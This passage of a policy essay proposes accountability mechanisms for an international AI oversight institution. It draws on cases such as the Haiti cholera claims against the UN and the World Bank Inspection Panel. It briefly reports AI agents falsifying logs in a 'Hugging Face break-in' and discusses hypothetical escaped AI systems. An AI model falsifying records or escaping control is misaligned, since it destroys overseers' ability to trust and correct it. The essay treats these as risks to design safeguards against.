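The office has outlasted the Kadi litigation, and the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Letter dated 28 March 2025 from the Ombudsperson* (2025) transmitted its 28th report. But the office's mandate runs for 36 months at a time, while the sanctions have no expiry date. As with the North Korea expert panel, a veto could end the review and leave the sanctions in force. An AI treaty should instead make the institution's exceptional powers lapse if the office that reviews them closes.

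### Cholera in Haiti

In October 2010 cholera broke out in Haiti downstream of a UN peacekeeping base with poor sanitation. The peacekeepers there had recently arrived from Nepal, where the disease was circulating. Close to 10,000 people died and about 800,000 fell ill.

A 1946 convention gives the UN immunity from national courts but also obliges it to offer some other way of settling private disputes. The UN's agreement with Haiti provided for a claims commission, but nobody set one up. In November 2011 lawyers filed claims for 5,000 cholera victims. The UN rejected the claims in February 2013 because it said they would require a review of political and policy matters. Victims then sued in New York, where a judge dismissed the case in January 2015 because of the UN's immunity. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2016.

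The UN's expert review did not hold it to account for the cholera outbreak in Haiti. In 2011, the four scientists it had appointed traced the outbreak to contamination of a river, but attributed it to a combination of circumstances and said that no group or individual was at fault. Two years later, writing independently of the UN, they named UN peacekeepers as the most likely source.

Public pressure eventually had some effect. In December 2016 the secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, apologised that the UN had not done enough and announced a plan to raise $400 million. By 2020 the UN had raised about 5% of this.

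The UN had a financial reason to resist the claims. The claimants asked for $100,000 for each death and $50,000 for each illness. Paying every victim at these rates would have cost about $41 billion, roughly five times the UN's annual peacekeeping budget. An AI institution that switched off the wrong power network could face claims on the same scale. Its members should agree in advance who would pay and up to what limit.

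Other organisations have less immunity than the UN. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled that the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, has only the limited immunity of a foreign government. The Indian villagers who had sued over a power plant still lost, because lower courts found that the case was based on conduct outside the United States.

### The World Bank Inspection Panel

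The World Bank created its Inspection Panel in 1993 after protests over a dam on India's Narmada river. Two or more people can complain to the panel if they believe a project harms them because the Bank broke its own policies. The panel's three members can question staff and read files, and they report directly to the Bank's board, not to its managers. Members cannot work for the Bank again after they leave the panel, so they have no reason to favor it in the hope of a later job there.

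The first complaint to the World Bank's Inspection Panel, in October 1994, concerned a planned hydroelectric dam in Nepal called Arun III. The Bank's board authorised an investigation, and the Bank withdrew from the project in August 1995. In 2000 the panel found that the Bank had broken its own policies in preparing to resettle about 58,000 farmers in an area of western China where Tibetan and Mongolian herders lived. China then withdrew its loan request and said it would pay for the resettlement itself, so the review kept the Bank out of the project but did not protect the herders.

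The World Bank's Inspection Panel cannot award compensation or stop a project. It checks whether the Bank followed its own policies, so it cannot find a violation if the Bank fully followed a harmful policy. Board members often resisted investigations in the panel's early years, until new rules in 1999 made it harder for them to refuse.

Unlike cholera victims in Haiti, people in a Nepali valley got a hearing. They had a right to complain, a written standard to rely on and investigators with access to the files. An AI institution could offer the same and add the power to order compensation.

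### What AI changes

An institution that relies on AI can fit the old adage cited in the IPS Journal commentary, "when everyone is in charge, no one is". Suppose the institution's AI mistakes a hospital's computers for an escaped system, a six-hour pause goes ahead and patients die. The staff say they followed advice from a system the council had approved. The supplier says the model met its specification and the staff gave it bad data. The member states point to the staff, whose expertise they had to trust, and the model itself cannot lose a job, pay damages or feel ashamed.

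Existing law offers little help. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) notes that the rules on giving reasons and on judicial review assume a human official, and that company law does not settle who is responsible when an AI system effectively makes the decision. It proposes treating the most powerful systems as actors in society, alongside people, states and companies, without granting them legal personhood. This may help lawyers notice how much power a system has. But holding the AI responsible would give everyone else an excuse, and no penalty can deter it the way losing a post deters an official.

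In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts who should deal with 24 AI risks and who is most exposed to them. The experts assigned most responsibility to developers, governments and regulators, and judged users and the general public most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues warn that the people best placed to prevent harm may therefore have too little incentive to do so. The survey measures opinion, but an institution would have the same split between responsibility and exposure if its staff made mistakes that harmed hospitals in another country.

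The treaty could close part of the gap by assigning responsibility for each kind of failure in advance. The table suggests one way to do this, which no institution has tried.

| What went wrong | Who answers | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The AI followed bad instructions | The council members who approved them | Questions in their national parliaments |
| The AI broke its instructions in a way that required tests would have revealed | The official who certified it | Loss of the post |
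| The supplier hid a known defect | The supplier | Damages and loss of the contract |
| An official skipped a required check | That official | Discipline |
| A member state supplied false data | That state | It bears the costs |
| Nobody could reasonably have foreseen the error | The institution as a whole | Compensation, with no individual penalty |

Blame can also fall unfairly on the nearest human. If an AI announces 30 disconnections an hour and an officer has time to check only 12, whoever set that pace, rather than the officer, should answer for the other 18.

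### A record of every decision

Answering these questions requires records made at the time. The next table lists the minimum record for each decision, using the pause in country D as an example.

| Record | Example | What a reviewer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The traffic logs, their sources and any data the AI could not get | Whether the evidence was false or incomplete |
| Model version | The model's digital fingerprint, instructions and settings | Whether staff used the version the council had approved |
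| Advice | The AI's full answer and the screen the duty officer saw | Whether the summary left out doubts or other options |
| Human checks | The facts the officer confirmed and how long it took | Whether approval was a formality |
| Dissent | The objections of analysts and of the two members who refused the extension | Whether anybody ignored a warning |
| Approval | The name of the person who approved each step and the power they used | Who has to explain it |
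| Result | Which servers stopped, for how long, and the harm | How much compensation the institution owes |

With these records, reviewers can run the case again. They can repeat it many times, since a language model may answer the same question differently each time. If the model originally recommended a pause and does so again in 97 of 100 runs, its advice was typical. If it does so in only 12, chance played a large part. Reviewers can also remove one log file at a time to see which evidence changes the result. This is more reliable than asking the AI for its reasons, because its explanation may not match what produced the answer.

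Agents in the Hugging Face break-in falsified logs, so the AI must not be able to edit the records. Staff could send copies to archives in two countries as events happen and publish a digital fingerprint of each record within the hour, so that any later change would show.

### Secrecy and review

The institution would have good reasons to keep some things secret. A published detection method helps the next attacker, and the records might contain a company's designs or identify a spy. Malanjum warns that governments may share less information with his office if they expect it to become public. But secrecy also hides mistakes, so different readers should get access at different times. The periods below are illustrative.

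| When | Who can read the record | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Council members | Everything except company secrets they do not need in order to vote |
| At any time | The reviewing court and the inspector general | Everything |
| Within three days | The owner of the machines | The reasons, the evidence that can be shared and how to appeal |
| After 30 days | The public | The action, its legal basis, the votes and the dissent |
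| After one year | The public | The record with sensitive passages blacked out |
| After five years | The public | The rest, unless the court extends secrecy for a particular passage |

Under this schedule, the institution can request secrecy but does not make the final decision. The court should be able to postpone the 30-day notice, because giving it could still endanger an operation in progress.

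Complaints will not reveal every mistake, because people who do not know that an AI system searched their data cannot object. Reviewers should therefore also examine a random sample of decisions. If five of 100 secret decisions were unjustified, a random sample of 20 would have about a 68% chance of including at least one.

### Choosing the reviewers

| Reviewer | Best question for it | Penalty it can impose | Main weakness |
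|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Did officials have the power and enough evidence? | It can annul decisions and award compensation | Slow, and powerless without jurisdiction |
| Inspector general | Did staff follow the rules? | Recommends discipline | Works inside the body it inspects |
| National parliaments | Did our government vote responsibly? | They can remove ministers and cut funding | They favour their own citizens |
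| Panel of scientists | Were the AI and the evidence sound? | None beyond its findings | May avoid assigning blame |
| Global citizens' assembly | Was the risk to some people worth the benefit to others? | None beyond its recommendations | No agreed mandate |

A court is the strongest of these checks because it can decide a case against the institution's wishes. It needs technical help, and a panel of scientists could provide this by rerunning the AI. The scientists should answer factual questions, such as whether the model would have spotted the hospital if it had received the complete logs. The Haiti panel shows the danger of having scientists also judge who was at fault.

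An inspector general can examine routine work that never reaches a court. The UN has had one, the Office of Internal Oversight Services, since 1994. The office reports to the General Assembly, for instance in *Activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (2025), and has reported separately on peacekeeping (UN Office of Internal Oversight Services, 2026).

Parliaments have power over ministers. In Denmark, for example, a minister needs backing from a parliamentary committee before important EU negotiations. But a parliament has to know whom to question. The IPS Journal commentary notes that few countries have an AI ministry, while the Basel Committee, which sets banking standards, works because its members have roughly the same job in their own countries. Parliaments also represent only their own voters. Grant and Keohane warn that relying on them could widen the gap between rich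 and poor countries, because rich countries are more often democratic.

### A global citizens' assembly

The political theorist Hélène Landemore wants ordinary people to have a say as well. In August 2026 Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposed three stages:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should not do, and models turn the answers into a draft constitution within months.
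2. Participants from around the world discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems moderating.
3. Citizens' assemblies and, where possible, referendums in individual countries feed into a global assembly, which can ratify, amend or replace the draft.

The assembly would set principles with no legal force, and it would not review an institution's decisions. Landemore compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments damage their reputations by ignoring. According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas had earlier suggested that a worldwide citizens' assembly could join or replace the appointed members of OpenAI's board, which would come closer to oversight. Connected by Data's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence* includes a model in which citizens review AI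 summits and scientific reports.

Randomly chosen citizens could judge whether the institution was right to risk a hospital's records to stop an escaped AI system, much as a jury weighs conduct after hearing experts. Some object that such citizens know too little about AI, and they would be poorly placed to decide whether a pattern of network traffic came from an escaped system. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, accepts that assemblies suit some questions better than others. There is also practical experience with such assemblies, including four EU panels of 200 randomly chosen citizens each (Landemore, 2023).

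Slowness is a weaker objection to an assembly that reviews the previous year's emergencies than to a body that makes decisions, because the assembly would have months for its review. Landemore concedes that the full process would take years, which is why she wants to begin with chatbots.

The most serious objection is that nobody has authorised 200 strangers to speak for humanity. Grant and Keohane argue that no worldwide public exists that could authorise them. A random draw of 200 people from the world's population would include about 35 Indians, while a country the size of Norway would have about an 87% chance of having no member. Landemore replies that the first democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them instead of discarding them. That is a fair defence of an imperfect start, but it doesn't give the assembly authority over a government that rejects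 its conclusions.

Using AI to summarise the consultation could also give the assembly a slanted account of the public's views. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* in which 25 leading models often showed more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries surveyed. Weinberg (2026) argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI.

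A modest version would avoid most of these difficulties. An assembly could meet once a year to examine a sample of closed cases, and the council would have to respond publicly to the assembly's recommendations within 60 days. The court would keep the power to annul decisions.

### Removing the director and controlling the money

Member states can misuse their power to punish. In April 2002 the United States called a special meeting of the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention to dismiss the director-general of its inspectorate, José Bustani, for alleged mismanagement. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, which could have complicated the case for war. The members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. A tribunal for international staff ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get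 the job back.

The opposite danger is that nobody can remove the director. If a two-member council like the one in the MIRI draft treaty could remove a director only by consensus, China could block the removal of a director who favoured it. In a council of nine, five members could suspend the director for 60 days while independent judges examined the charges. The council could then dismiss the director only if the judges found misconduct and six members voted for dismissal.

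The largest funders can also put pressure on an institution by withholding money. This can restrain an institution that exceeds its powers, but a country under inspection can also do it to weaken the inspectors. Reviewers are especially vulnerable to funding shortages. Malanjum reports that the UN's cash shortage was disrupting his travel to interview applicants in person, which he considers critical for judging their credibility. An AI treaty could reserve a fixed share of the budget for reviewers, perhaps 3%.

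### Protecting whistleblowers

Staff will often know about misconduct before any reviewer does. In 2014 Anders Kompass, a UN human rights official, gave French authorities a confidential report on the sexual abuse of children by peacekeepers in the Central African Republic. The UN suspended him in 2015, and its internal oversight office investigated him. An outside panel criticised the office's head for failing to protect its independence. The UN cleared Kompass in January 2016, and he resigned later that year.

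Employees of an AI institution should be able to report to someone outside it, such as the reviewing court. Showing secret evidence to a judge with clearance should never count as a leak. If the institution dismisses someone who has made a report, it should have to prove it had another reason, and the employee should keep the job until the court decides. The supplier's engineers need the same protection, because they may be the only people who know about a defect or a hidden loyalty in the AI.

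False reports can also do damage, and an intelligence service could plant one to disrupt an investigation. Reviewers should be able to check a report before anybody acts on it.

### Compensation and withdrawal

Compensating owners for mistaken pauses would be cheap. If a server earns its owner $16 an hour, pausing 2,000 servers for six hours costs $192,000. Eighteen such mistakes in five years, as in the earlier example of false alarms, would cost about $3.5 million. The owners of the 1,960 clean servers in country D would receive about $940,000 for the 30 hours their servers were paused.

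Members could pay in advance into a fund that compensates owners without requiring proof of fault. The fund should be separate from the operating budget, or staff might hesitate to order a justified pause because the compensation could come out of their colleagues' salaries. Owners who falsified their logs would get nothing. Deaths and large blackouts would need a higher limit, backed by a binding promise from the members to refill the fund, so that the institution would not have to rely on donations as the UN did after the Haiti outbreak.

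The right to withdraw gives weaker states some protection against an abusive institution and gives its staff a reason to treat them fairly. But a state can also withdraw to escape inspection. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country leave after three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

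An AI treaty could require a year's notice of withdrawal, but a government could finish a large training run in that time. Notice should therefore trigger an immediate inspection of the country's largest computing clusters. The country would remain liable for harm it had caused as a member, and the remaining members would replace their cryptographic key shares so that the departing country's share no longer worked.
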